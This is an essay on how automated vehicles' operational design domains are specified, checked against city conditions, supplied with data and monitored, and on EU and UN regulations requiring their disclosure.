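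Two companies can write valid OpenODD files using different taxonomies, and a city cannot compare the files until somebody maps one taxonomy onto the other. Iggulden (2026) reports in *Interoperability and cross‑domain collaboration take center stage at ASAM's Technical Seminar 2026* that Volkswagen is using OpenODD for its driverless vans with an elaborate taxonomy of its own. Andreas Richter, who manages that work, told the seminar that the industry is still not always clear about terms as basic as "ODD" and "service area".

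*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) encodes the ISO taxonomy in Pkl, a language that Apple developed for configuring its phones. The template gives each attribute a type, a permitted range and sometimes a default. The direction of travel has no default, so a developer has to choose left or right before the program will produce a file. The template caps speed limits at 30. When Skoglund and colleagues entered 31, the program did not produce the ODD and reported which rule the value had broken.

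This catches typing errors and omissions, which is useful in a document with hundreds of entries. It does not test whether the car can drive safely at 30, or whether 30 was the right cap. The exported example also gives a speed limit of 15.0 without a unit and a lane width of 2.8 without stating whether that is a minimum. A person would guess both correctly, but a program comparing the file with a city's road map needs them to be specified.

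Units sometimes get mixed up, even in standards. Khastgir illustrates how one limit can depend on another with a vehicle that may drive at up to 70 miles per hour in dry weather and 40 in rain. The corresponding example in the ISO standard uses the same numbers but in kilometres per hour. The mismatch is harmless there because the vehicle is imaginary.

### Conditions that the declaration does not mention

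An ODD declaration may cover roads, rain and speed without mentioning smoke. Whether smoke is inside the ODD then depends on how the declaration is read. Under a restrictive reading, the ODD contains only the conditions that the developer explicitly included, so smoke is outside, while under a permissive reading it contains everything that the developer did not exclude, so smoke is inside.

Shakeri adopts the permissive reading as a basic assumption and gives two reasons why a specification might omit smoke. The car's sensors may work well in smoke, so the developer saw no need for a limit, or the car may be unable to detect smoke. The permissive reading allows the car to drive in smoke in both cases.

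Skoglund and colleagues chose a restrictive ODD, in which the developer has to list every acceptable condition. This makes the ODD longer, but it is safer for an outside reader because forgetting a condition excludes it rather than allowing it. ISO's rule about finer attributes shortens the list but brings back some of the permissive reading, because a developer who includes "rainfall" has also accepted cloudbursts without mentioning them.

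Neither reading covers a condition missing from the taxonomy. If the taxonomy has no entry for wet concrete, a restrictive ODD cannot exclude it, and a car that drives into wet concrete may still be within its declared ODD on every listed attribute.

### Conditions allowed singly but not together

The simplest way to declare an operational design domain is a checklist with one row per attribute. Khastgir prints one for an imaginary car that is allowed on motorways, then rewrites it as structured text and adds a rule combining two attributes, which the checklist could not express: "In rainfall we do not allow [motorways]." The car is still allowed on other roads in rain.

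Suppose a car may drive in rain, at night and above 60 kilometres per hour, but not in all three conditions at once. With two options for each attribute, there are eight combinations, and the developer wants to exclude one. In a checklist, the developer can only strike out whole rows, so excluding that combination means giving up all driving in rain, all driving at night or all driving above 60 kilometres per hour. Each of these choices removes four of the eight combinations. If the developer keeps every row, the declared domain includes a combination that the car cannot handle.

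A logical formula removes exactly one:

not (rain and night and speed > 60).

The formula is equivalent to the rule "if it is raining at night, drive at 60 or less". Shakeri builds specifications from statements about single attributes, joined by "and" and negated by "not", and leaves conditional statements to future work. But "and" and "not" are enough to express any ordinary if–then rule, as the formula shows. Shakeri's grammar has no way to express time, so a specification could not include a limit such as two minutes of heavy rain.

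*VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) describes a tool that automates the check for rules of this kind. The tool translates an ODD from YAML into logic and passes it to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions. In the paper's example, a parking assistant needs a space longer than 12 metres, on a curve. It must not operate where the surface has puddles or snow and the space is also either on the shoulder or partly in the car's own lane. A 13-metre space on a curve, on a snow-covered shoulder, meets the supported conditions but falls outside the full ODD because snow and shoulder occur together.

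The tool can also check whether an ODD's requirements conflict, without being given a situation to test. If one module requires a speed above 60 and another requires a speed below 50, no situation can satisfy both, and the solver reports that the ODD is empty. In trials with up to 5,000 situations and an ODD of 1,000 variables, running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations.

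### Does the city fit inside the ODD?

Checking one situation at a time helps a car already on the road, but a city deciding whether to admit the car needs to check all of its conditions in advance. Writing the problem in terms of sets helps with this.

Let A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ be the ranges of values that the n attributes can take. Every possible combination of values belongs to their product,

Ω = A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ.

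The ODD is the subset of Ω that satisfies the developer's specification:

D = {x in Ω : x satisfies the specification}.

Shakeri uses this construction in an example of a car restricted to motorways, without pedestrians, at up to 60 kilometres per hour. The combination (motorway, no pedestrian, 50) lies in D. Through a small slip, the formula requires a speed below 60, so it places a car travelling at exactly 60 outside its ODD, although the prose description permits that speed.

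Shakeri calls the whole product Ω the operational domain. But Ω includes combinations that may never occur, such as snow at midday in August, and a city cares only about what happens on its own streets. So let T be the part of Ω that does occur there, which ISO calls the target operational domain. The car's ODD covers the city if every element of T is also in D:

T ⊆ D.

If the condition fails, the elements of T that are not in D are the situations the car will meet but was not designed for.

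Consider a city described by four attributes with two values each:

- road: street or ring road
- light: day or night
- rain: below 2.5 millimetres an hour, or 2.5 and above
- speed of the surrounding traffic: up to 60 kilometres per hour, or above 60

The product Ω has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. Traffic on the streets never exceeds 60, which rules out four of them, so T has 12. The car's operational design domain includes both kinds of road, day and night, both levels of rain and both ranges of speed, except when rain of 2.5 millimetres or more coincides with night and traffic above 60.

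| Road and traffic speed | Day, little or no rain | Day, rain | Night, little or no rain | Night, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, up to 60 km/h | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Ring road, up to 60 km/h | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Ring road, above 60 km/h | Inside | Inside | Inside | **Outside** |

One of the city's 12 combinations is outside the ODD, so T is not a subset of D. A checklist of single attributes would have missed the problem, because the ODD includes every value of every attribute. Checking attributes two at a time would also have missed it, because the ODD includes rain at night on the streets, rain in fast traffic by day, and fast traffic on dry nights.

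The sets also clarify a confusing passage in the ISO standard. ISO writes that the target operational domain will often be a superset of the ODD, and a few lines later that the ODD can generally be expected to be the superset. The first statement describes how things tend to be, since real places contain more than developers plan for, while the second describes how they ought to be if the car is to drive there. Neither is true in the example, because three of the ODD's 14 combinations, which have fast traffic on streets, do not occur in this city, and the city has one combination that the ODD lacks.

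The city could remove the failing combination from T by keeping the car off the ring road on rainy nights, or the developer could do the testing needed to add that combination to D. Otherwise the car needs a safe way to respond when the combination occurs, and ISO calls for such measures wherever a place has conditions outside the ODD. Slowing down to 60 would not bring the car back inside the ODD, because the limit applies to the speed of the surrounding traffic. It would if the developer had written the limit for the car's own speed, but the car would then be slower than all the other traffic on a wet road at night.

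The subset check does not show how much of the driving each combination accounts for. One combination out of 12 could account for a few hours a year or for most winter evenings.

With a realistic number of attributes, the table would be too large to fill in by hand. A solver like the one Rafie and colleagues use could instead search for a combination that is in T but not in D. The city fits if there is no such combination. Otherwise, the solver can print one, which here would be the ring road on a rainy night in fast traffic. VeriODD does not offer this check, but the logic is the same. It is harder to get a description of T from the city in the same terms as the description of D.

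Both descriptions also need the same cut-off points. The robotaxi company whose cars pull over when rain exceeds 8 millimetres an hour has set its limit inside Khastgir's "heavy" band, which runs from 7.6 to 50. If the city records only the band, an hour of heavy rain could be inside or outside the ODD. The checker can treat the whole band as outside the ODD, which is safe but excludes some driving that the car can handle, or the city can supply the original measurements.

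### From the ODD to the training data

Much of what a car can recognise depends on the images and recordings it learned from. A developer may include rain at night in the ODD but have almost no recordings of it. Rabe's 2026 doctoral project, *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, proposes a method for finding such gaps.

Rabe describes the ODD as a set of scenarios. Each scenario combines a model of how the car may move, models of how other road users may move, and a description of the surroundings, such as a highway with light of at least 500 lux. Logical constraints remove combinations that make no sense, such as a car crossing a highway at right angles. A "support function" assigns to each scenario s the set R(s) of recordings that show it.

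Rabe defines three properties of a dataset in words, and two of them can be written as counts. A dataset is complete if R(s) contains at least one recording for every scenario s in the ODD. Its support is sufficient if every R(s) contains at least some minimum number k of recordings. In the example of the city car, a dataset of a million images would be incomplete if none of them showed the ring road on a rainy day. The third property, that the dataset represents the ODD without bias, is harder to specify because the scenario frequencies have to come from outside the ODD, for example from a city's weather records.

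A recording can also be traced back to the scenario it shows. A recording that matches no scenario lies outside the ODD, and Rabe suggests removing such data to reduce the cost of training. That could be a mistake for some systems, because a car whose ODD excludes heavy rain may need examples of it to learn to recognise that it has left the ODD. ISO asks for tests at and beyond the boundary of the ODD for a similar reason.

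Rabe expects that developers could shrink their datasets substantially without losing performance, but has not yet run the planned tests on three public driving datasets, KITTI, Cityscapes and nuScenes. The method's practical value will depend on how reliably people or software can label the recordings, since a wrongly labelled image would count as support for a scenario it does not show.

### Where written ODDs fail

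Many declarations still contain limits without numbers. *Operational Design Domains in Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) summarises the conditions for Drive Pilot, Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system. Some are precise, such as a maximum speed of 60 kilometres per hour and a minimum of two lanes. The system also asks the driver to take over in "heavy rain", for which the summary gives no figure. Mercedes-Benz presumably has an internal threshold, since the software must decide when to make that request, but a road authority cannot compare the threshold with its rainfall records unless it is stated.

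An error in a numerical limit can be obvious to an engineer and still make an automated check give the wrong result. One line of Khastgir's sample text permits curves with a "radius of curvature [< 1/500 m]", which literally means a radius of less than two millimetres. The intended limit is almost certainly a curvature below 1/500 per metre, which corresponds to a radius of more than 500 metres. A program that applied the limit as written would reject every road.

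Other limits are precise but concern something the vehicle cannot sense. If a developer declares a minimum road friction of 0.4, a road authority with its own measurements can check in advance which roads qualify, and so compare T with D on paper. But the car may not detect that a bend has dropped below the limit until it brakes. DGITM's rule that descriptors must be observable would exclude friction from the ODD unless outside equipment could supply the value. The ODD would then contain only limits that somebody can monitor, but it would omit one of the main influences on stopping distance.

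It seems better to keep such limits and state who should monitor them. A format from the NDS Association, an industry body for digital maps, lets a server attach permission for automated driving to individual map features. The server can also set conditions on that permission, and it can use data that the car does not have, such as temporary road closures or reports from other cars in the fleet. The car then depends on its connection to the server and on the age of the data, so its ODD would have to include conditions on both.

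Some descriptions of weather work for a human observer but are misleading when applied to certain sensors. Khastgir grades snowfall by how far a person can see, from more than a kilometre in light snow to less than half a kilometre in heavy snow. A human safety operator can judge this by looking out of the window. But these grades apply directly only to sensors that use the same wavelengths as the human eye. Radar uses different wavelengths, so "moderate snow" does not directly indicate how far it can detect objects.

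The same problem can arise between two versions of one ODD. Khastgir reprints both a checklist and a text version from the Capri project, which ran an off-road trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. The checklist permits snow and standing water in "small depths only", but the text version permits both without a depth limit. A safety operator using the checklist would stop the vehicle at a deep puddle, while a vehicle programmed from the text would continue. The text also permits rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour but omits the averaging period that the standard requires.

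OpenODD and the Pkl templates both make it possible to generate every version from a single master file, which would keep the versions consistent. Skoglund and colleagues rate their own solution as only partly readable for human reviewers, even with diagrams, and only partly traceable, because linking each entry to the original taxonomy still depends on careful translation by hand. Even with a master file, somebody at the Capri trial would still have had to decide how many centimetres of water count as a small depth.

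## How the description is filled with data

In the imaginary city with the ring road, the combination of rain, night and fast traffic lay outside the car's ODD. How much driving this rules out depends on the combination's exposure, the share of driving time or distance that cars spend in it. To calculate exposure, an analyst needs rainfall, traffic speeds and traffic volumes for the same road at the same hours. Different organisations usually hold these records, having collected them for other purposes.

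### What the existing records measure

Road inventories and digital maps list lane widths, gradients, junctions and speed limits for whole networks, which covers most of NIST's Nominal layer. But they don't show how much traffic each road carries. A ring road may make up 2% of a city's street length and carry 30% of its traffic. Traffic counts could be used to weight each road by its traffic, but most networks have counters on only a small part of their roads, so analysts have to estimate the other volumes with a model.

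Each weather station keeps a long, regular record, but only for a single point. *Information exchange between traffic management centres and automated vehicles* (Kulmala, Kotilainen and colleagues, 2023) puts the density of road weather stations at about one per 50 kilometres, or lower where bad weather is rare, so a fog bank can be 25 kilometres from the nearest station. *Advancing Road Safety Through Data Integration, Location Accuracy, and Risk-Based Route Optimization* (Skaug, 2025) finds that wrong locations and missing entries still limit how analysts can use crash reports.

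None of these records shows how drivers behave around each other. To capture that, researchers at RWTH Aachen University flew a drone over German motorways and published the paths of about 110,000 vehicles as a dataset called highD. An overhead camera captures every gap and lane change without the blind spots of a car's own sensors. But it covers only about 420 metres of road, so a car travelling at 30 metres per second is in view for just 14 seconds. The drone also flew by day in good weather, so highD has no data on driving in rain or at night.

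Instrumented cars log whole trips. The largest study of this kind, SHRP 2, fitted cameras, radar and satellite positioning to the cars of more than 3,500 people at six places in the United States between 2010 and 2013. It recorded 34.5 million miles. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (Ali, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) explains that software can search such logs for a condition and add up the miles driven in it, which makes them the most direct source of data on exposure. However, the logs describe only the drivers, places and years recorded.

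### The Virginia Tech tool

The tool that the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute built for NIST combines existing datasets. Its inputs include census data and ten years of records from the national database of fatal crashes (Virginia Tech, 2022). For each of 30 large American cities, the tool shows monthly weather, route types and crash data. NIST suggests using it to choose where to test a vehicle. Users can also set a speed limit or road type and see how much of the road network remains. For example, a developer whose car is limited to 35 miles per hour could check how much of Chicago it could reach.

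The tool would be less help with the ring road, because monthly weather figures show how wet November is but not how often rain coincides with fast traffic at night. Virginia Tech describes the tool as a prototype and says that other cities and datasets are easy to add.

Fatal crash records also need care, because they show where people died, not how much people drove there. Ali and Sullivan, who both worked on the tool, later measured the difference for turning at a junction. Turning accounted for 2.3% of randomly chosen moments of ordinary driving in SHRP 2, but 13.3% of vehicles in fatal crashes and 27.3% of vehicles in other police-recorded crashes were turning. Using the crash shares to estimate exposure would overestimate turning by a factor of about six or twelve.

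Part of that difference comes from definitions, which can vary between datasets even when the column names match. For crashes, Ali and colleagues also counted turns by the other vehicles involved, but the samples of ordinary driving mostly lack that information. Those samples also include only driving above 5 miles per hour, so they leave out cars waiting to turn.

Even the total distance driven can be hard to obtain. Ali and colleagues wanted the national mileage of passenger vehicles from model year 1997 onwards, but the federal totals can't be split that way. So they multiplied the number of registered vehicles of each age by the average annual mileage at that age, and summed over ten years. The resulting total can be used as the denominator for national crash rates, but it can't be divided into wet and dry miles.

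### Three sightings in 10,000 trips

The simplest way to estimate exposure is to divide the number of sightings by the number of samples. Ali and colleagues found 754 turns in 32,581 samples, or 2.3%. If the samples are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 2.15% to 2.48%, which is precise enough for most purposes.

Suppose a fleet met dense fog on 3 of 10,000 trips, an estimated rate of 0.03%. Quite different true rates could have produced the same count. If the true rate were 8.8 trips in 10,000, a fleet would see three or fewer foggy trips only 2.5% of the time. If it were 0.62 trips in 10,000, a fleet would see three or more only 2.5% of the time. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 trips in 10,000. The upper end is 14 times the lower end, and this uncertainty carries over into any risk calculation that uses the exposure estimate.

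The relative error shrinks with the square root of the number of sightings. To get within 10% of the true rate, the fleet would need about 384 sightings, which would take 1.3 million trips at the estimated rate. For a condition the fleet never met in 10,000 trips, the formula for failure-free miles gives an upper bound of about 3 trips in 10,000 at 95% confidence. So a condition the fleet has never met could still be as common as the fog appeared to be.

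This assumes that the sightings are independent, which is seldom true of weather. If the three trips ran into the same fog on the same morning, they count as only one independent sighting, and the interval for a count of one runs from 0.025 to 5.6. If every fog affects three trips, the rate could be anywhere from 0.08 to 17 trips in 10,000.

A share of trips also differs from a share of driving time. If every trip lasts 20 minutes and a car spends 2 minutes in the fog on each trip where it occurs, the exposure is 0.003% of driving time, a tenth of the figure for trips. Two companies could correctly report different exposures from the same log.

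### Conditions that the road reports to the car

Long-run frequencies help an assessor decide what to test, but a car on the road needs current data, such as whether there is fog ahead. In 2021, Griffor still listed ways of getting such data to vehicles as future work. TM4CAD, a research project that Europe's road directors funded until March 2023, proposed a way to deliver it.

*Implementation aspects of Distributed ODD attribute Value Awareness* (Vreeswijk, Khastgir and colleagues, 2023) describes the proposal, in which the car measures some conditions itself and gets the rest from roadside equipment or other services. For example, its sensors may not be able to measure how dense a fog bank is before the car enters it. A roadside weather station measures the visibility and transmits it, and the car compares the value with its own limit. If the car needs a value and cannot get it from any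 source, it should not drive itself there.

In TM4CAD, the traffic centre supplies information but does not switch the automation on or off, whereas in the NDS Association format a server evaluates the conditions and sends the car a permission. TM4CAD's arrangement fits Griffor's distinction between design choices and measurements better, because the authority only has to publish the visibility and the company can keep its own visibility limit private.

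Vreeswijk and colleagues sort the conditions by whether the car would leave its ODD at a fixed place, such as a tunnel, or at one that varies, such as a patch of fog. They also sort them by whether the car can know in advance that it will leave. Roadworks move around, but the road authority schedules them, so a car can plan for them if it receives the schedule. Oddly, ice on the road counts as fixed and snow as variable, presumably because ice tends to form on the same bridges. They also rate rainfall in millimetres per hour as probably much less useful than visibility, which they list separately for ordinary light and for the infrared light that laser sensors use.

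Kulmala and colleagues identified 40 high-priority attributes by considering the needs of vehicle developers, traffic managers and maintenance contractors, and how important each condition is for safety. Sixteen of these attributes concern weather, light and other surroundings. They also recommended how quickly the data should arrive and how accurate it should be once automated vehicles make up a considerable share of motorway traffic.

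| Recommended quality | Traffic jam clearing | Bad weather | Roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before a new event is reported | Under 2 min | Under 5 min | Under 2 min |
| Time between routine refreshes | Under 2 min | Under 20 min | Under 5 min |
| Location accuracy | 10 m | 100 m | 10 m, or 10 cm for a recommended path |
| Share of events missed | 4% | 5% | 2% |

Road authorities were far from meeting these targets in 2023. The first report of an event typically took about 10 minutes, during which a car at 100 kilometres per hour covers almost 17 kilometres. Authorities often knew only which two junctions an event was between, an error of half a kilometre to 10 kilometres. Kulmala and colleagues expect connected vehicles to bring authorities much closer to the targets by reporting what they encounter. Contracts that require crews to transmit their position could do the same for roadworks.

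Even the targets may be too loose for fog. Vreeswijk and colleagues argue that updates have to arrive faster than the condition changes, and that visibility can change significantly in about a minute. A five-minute delay is too long by that standard. At a 2% miss rate, a car that relied on the service alone would also not know about one in fifty sets of roadworks.

### Deciding whether the car is still inside

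Vreeswijk and colleagues want the car to determine at every moment whether it is inside or outside its ODD. But a single reading outside the limit should not usually trigger a stop, since spray from a lorry can cut visibility for a second. They propose attaching a time to every condition that can change without warning, so that the car responds only if the violation lasts that long. Careful developers also set the limit short of the point where the car would lose control.

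*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) estimates the combined effect of several moderately bad conditions while the car drives, which checking each limit separately does not show. Its example is a parking system. The method starts from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and traces its possible causes back to measurable conditions like fog, low sun or speed. Each event becomes a node in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which every node has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. Experts set the initial probabilities, and test data can refine them. Other nodes represent the quality of the training data, the uncertainty of the detector and the adequacy of its tests.

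When a sensor detects a condition, the program enters it as evidence e and calculates the probability of the outcome of interest q:

P(q | e) = P(q, e) / P(e).

Suppose the pedestrian detector works properly 99% of the time in clear air and 80% of the time in fog, and there is fog 5% of the time. Without a weather reading, the probability that the detector is working is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.80, or about 98%. Once the car detects fog, that probability falls to 80%, and the car can slow down or stop. However, the calculation assumes the reading is correct. If the fog sensor misses the fog and reports clear air, the calculated probability is 99% when the actual probability is 80%.

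Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also let a program learn the ODD's limits from simulated drives, and the results need checking. One learned rule puts speeds above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD. Another, for the same light, visibility and sun angle, puts speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it if there is little rain. These rules contradict each other, probably because the first is missing an upper limit. For fast driving in heavier rain, two other rules put visibility up to 2,615 metres inside the ODD and anything better outside it. No engineer would choose that limit, which most likely reflects a few simulated runs. A logic solver would catch the contradiction between the speed rules, but recognising the error in the visibility rules takes someone who knows how fog affects a camera.

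A car can also be within every declared limit and still encounter something its software was not trained to handle. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a 2026 paper on cameras used to land aircraft, notes that the limits set for a whole system do not always match the range of data its machine-learning parts can handle. Checking the ODD therefore does not replace checking the detector's inputs.

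### What the car does on leaving

The options depend mostly on how early the warning comes. Vreeswijk and colleagues point out that before departure, an operator can choose another route, delay the trip or send a vehicle with a wider ODD. With several minutes' notice, the car can take an exit, or a remote assistant can pick a good place to park. If conditions allow reduced operation, the car can continue at a lower speed. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites research in which the monitor triggers this reduced operation before the limit is reached. The response can therefore be gradual, even though a vehicle is always either inside or outside its ODD.

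With only seconds left, a Level 3 system hands over to its driver, and a Level 4 system performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends with the car stopped. Vreeswijk and colleagues set out the order of preference in a draft international standard:

1. Stop on the hard shoulder or in a roadside parking place.
2. Move to the slowest lane within reach and stop there.
3. Stop in the current lane.
4. Brake in a straight line, if the car can no longer be sure of following its lane.

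The car should brake at less than 0.4 g so that the traffic behind has time to react. At 0.4 g, a car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour needs about 98 metres to stop. If it first detects a fog bank 50 metres ahead, it will stop inside the fog, perhaps in a live lane, which is the outcome road authorities fear most. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) distinguishes a minimal risk condition from a safe state because stopping may be the least dangerous option available and still carry an unacceptable risk. If a roadside station had reported the fog five minutes earlier, the car would have been about 8 kilometres away from it at the time.

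### Old maps, selective fleets and changing streets

A map starts to go out of date as soon as somebody has surveyed the road. If a stretch of road changes on average once every two years, and changes occur at random, the chance that an entry t years old is wrong is

1 − e^(−t/2).

In a map three months old, about 12% of these entries would be wrong, or about six on a route with 50 such stretches. Monthly updates would reduce that to two. Most of the errors will be harmless, like a repainted kerb, but the map does not show which ones. A time stamp lets the car treat an old value as unknown. The car then has to measure the condition itself or avoid the stretch. This is safer than trusting the old value, but slow updates then shrink the area where the car can drive.

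Fleet logs have a different weakness, because companies choose where and when their cars drive. The robotaxi company whose cars pull over when rain exceeds 8 millimetres an hour will log almost no driving in heavier rain. A city that relied on its logs would conclude that such rain hardly ever affects traffic. The logs describe the part of the operational domain inside the ODD, so the city needs a rain gauge and its own traffic counts to measure how much lies outside.

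An analyst can correct some of the bias by reweighting. If cars meet roadworks in 1% of their driving time at night and 0.1% by day, a fleet that does 80% of its driving at night will record an exposure of 0.82%. To estimate the exposure of a service that does 20% of its driving at night, the analyst applies the new shares to the same two rates and gets 0.28%. The correction works only if the fleet has driven enough in both periods and recorded the time of day. It also can't correct for a difference that nobody recorded, such as a habit of avoiding streets near schools.

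Even an unbiased measurement can become wrong when traffic changes. The SHRP 2 drivers finished recording in 2013, several years before rental electric scooters appeared in American cities, so an estimate of exposure to scooters from their logs would be close to zero. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025) want developers to keep monitoring and updating the safety argument after release, and use a vehicle's response to leaving its ODD as their example. An exposure figure in such an argument would need a date and a plan for measuring it again.

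For rare conditions, the new measurement may take a long time to show a change. Suppose the fleet that encountered fog on 3 of 10,000 trips encounters it on 9 of the next 10,000. Even if the true rate had stayed the same, the later period would have nine or more of the twelve encounters about 7% of the time. With twice as many trips in each period, and counts of 6 and 18, the corresponding chance would be about 1%. A company that waited for that much evidence would have driven another 10,000 trips using the old exposure figure.

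## What regulators require developers to disclose

Data from weather stations, traffic counters and research fleets can describe the operational domain without a developer's help, but only the developer can declare the ODD. Whether the developer must declare it, and in how much detail, depends on where it plans to operate its vehicles. As of December 2026, the European Union has detailed rules in force, and a United Nations regulation is close to taking effect. Great Britain has passed an Act that leaves much of the detail to later rules, and California adopted new rules this year. The US federal government collects crash reports but does not require anyone to declare an ODD before selling a vehicle.

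### The European Union

An ADS that drives without human supervision needs type approval under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The regulation covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that run between two hubs on a fixed route, and cars that park themselves.

The manufacturer applies with an information document, which has one line for the ODD, "Operational design domain/Boundary conditions". A longer documentation package describes the ODD in terms such as maximum speed, type of road, countries or areas, and required weather (for example, "no snow"). The authority must keep this package available for at least ten years after production ends. The hazard analysis and the detailed test plans and results are confidential and stay with the manufacturer, but officials may inspect them, for example at its engineering offices. An official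 who later wants to know which conditions the tests covered may therefore have to go back to the company.

The ADS must be able to recognise seven listed conditions: rain and snow, time of day, light intensity, fog and mist, road and lane markings, category of road, and geographical area where applicable. The list has no units or thresholds, so one manufacturer could declare "no heavy rain" and another "rainfall below 7.6 millimetres an hour, averaged over ten minutes". An official might send back the vaguer declaration, because the package must state the ODD's limits "where appropriate to ADS performance", but the regulation prescribes no taxonomy or file format that would exclude it. The list omits road friction and traffic density, though a manufacturer may add them.

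Guidance from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, confirms that the manufacturer decides how to define the ODD and justifies its choice to the approval authority (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*). The evidence must show that the ADS meets the requirements in the actual places the ODD includes. If the manufacturer adds a place, the authority has to amend the approval and may want more tests. For places already included, Ciuffo and colleagues see no need for further verification tests once the authority has granted approval.

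Where national law allows, a local transport authority may ask the operator to show how the vehicle will handle expected local conditions before the authority lets a service start, as long as this does not duplicate the type approval. This would be a good time to check whether those conditions fall within the ODD, and Ciuffo and colleagues encourage manufacturers and authorities to discuss the match early. The check requires the ODD and the local conditions to be described in the same terms, but neither the regulation nor the guidance specifies any such terms.

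### Where the European rules give numbers

The regulation is much more exact about some of the situations that the vehicle must survive. When another vehicle cuts in, the requirement depends on the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. The ADS must avoid a crash whenever the time to collision at the moment of the cut-in is above

TTC = v / (2β) + ρ + τ / 2,

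where v is the closing speed, β is the car's maximum deceleration, ρ is the time it needs to start braking and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. For an ordinary car, the regulation sets β at 6 metres per second squared, ρ at 0.1 seconds and τ at 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 60 kilometres per hour, the threshold is 1.64 seconds, or a gap of about 27 metres. For a bus with standing passengers, which may brake at only 2.4 metres per second squared in this situation, it is 3.63 seconds, or about 60 metres. The other vehicle must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

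This formula defines a region in two dimensions, closing speed and time to collision, within which the vehicle must avoid any crash. This is the closest the regulation comes to setting a requirement on the operational state space.

It also shows what happens when a description omits a dimension. The thresholds apply "independently of environmental conditions", but braking at 6 metres per second squared requires a friction coefficient of at least 0.61. On a slippery wet road with a coefficient of 0.4, a car can brake at only about 3.9 metres per second squared. At a closing speed of 60 kilometres per hour, it would need 2.37 seconds to avoid the crash by braking alone. Between 1.64 and 2.37 seconds, the rule therefore requires the car to avoid a crash that braking cannot prevent. A manufacturer can exclude slippery roads from the ODD if the car has some way to identify them. It can also depart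 from the regulation's parameters if it documents its own assumptions and supports them with data from vehicles in service.

A footnote suggests that authorities could accept an overall risk of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, when an ADS first enters the market. The figure comes from European accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use a different metric if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

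Because the limit is per hour, it is stricter per mile for faster vehicles. A shuttle averaging 10 miles per hour could have one death per 100 million miles, while a coach averaging 60 could have only 0.17. Showing by driving alone that a vehicle meets the limit is as hard as it was for Kalra and Paddock's fleet. It would take about 30 million hours without a death to show this with 95% confidence. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, the yearly limit on registrations for one type under the EU's small-series scheme, would have to drive day and night for more than two years. An authority that applies this criterion before launch therefore has to rely on an argument based on tests, simulations and experience elsewhere.

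### Before and after European approval

As Ciuffo and colleagues interpret the regulation, the approval authority agrees on test parameters that give sufficient coverage and chooses which of the tests to conduct or witness. It must carry out some physical tests but decides how many, and it is not expected to repeat the manufacturer's test programme. If the ODD includes several member states, the authority needs evidence that the vehicle obeys the traffic rules in each, but it does not have to test the vehicle in all of them.

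The regulation also requires the manufacturer to demonstrate, to the authority's satisfaction, that the vehicle remains under safe control in any untested condition that may occur within the ODD. It does not specify how the manufacturer should infer this from the tests. Authorities may set minimum coverage thresholds "for various metrics", but the regulation does not name the metrics or give any values.

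If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate that records the declared ODD and maximum speed. An addendum lists the member states and areas where the manufacturer has declared that the ADS was assessed against local traffic rules.

After approval, the manufacturer must report serious crashes without delay. It has one month to report certain other problems that it needs to remedy, including driving outside the ODD. Once a year, it submits a wider report that also covers newly discovered scenarios relevant to safety. In this report, the manufacturer must show that the vehicle has performed consistently with the assessment made before it went on the market.

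The annual figures are overall rates per hour of operation or per kilometre, which makes that comparison difficult. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million kilometres in a year, 5% of them in rain, and makes eight emergency stops, six of them in rain. The reported rate is four stops per million kilometres. The next year, the fleet drives the same distance, but 10% of it in rain. Even if the vehicles perform exactly as before in each type of weather, the expected rate rises to about seven. An official who sees only the overall rates would think the software had become worse. In a drier year, the overall rate could hide a real decline in performance.

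Authorities can ask for the data behind the report, and the vehicle's recorder would be a useful source. For events such as emergency manoeuvres, it has to store the date, time, position, software version and, where appropriate, the reason. It does not have to store weather or lighting conditions. An investigator could look up the rainfall for that place and time, but the precision would depend on the nearest gauge.

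The newest European rules require more exact values, but only for parking. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step towards allowing self-parking cars in unlimited numbers. The manufacturer must specify the car's maximum speed, which may not exceed 30 kilometres per hour, the distances at which it reacts to objects, and the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect. The French ministry's guidance kept such detection limits out of the ODD, partly because they are so revealing. Under the EU regulation, disclosing the limit makes it easy to check, because testers place an object of the declared size in the car's path, on ramps and behind curves, and see whether the car stops.

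### The United Nations regulation

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulation for countries that use type approval is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) describes it as a draft, numbered 185, and gives governments six months to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying treaty object. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, belongs to a separate agreement that also includes countries with self-certification, such as the United States.

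Both texts require a safety case. The parallel text also requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and report on their vehicles after deployment, according to the summary in *ADS* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues documents from these negotiations.

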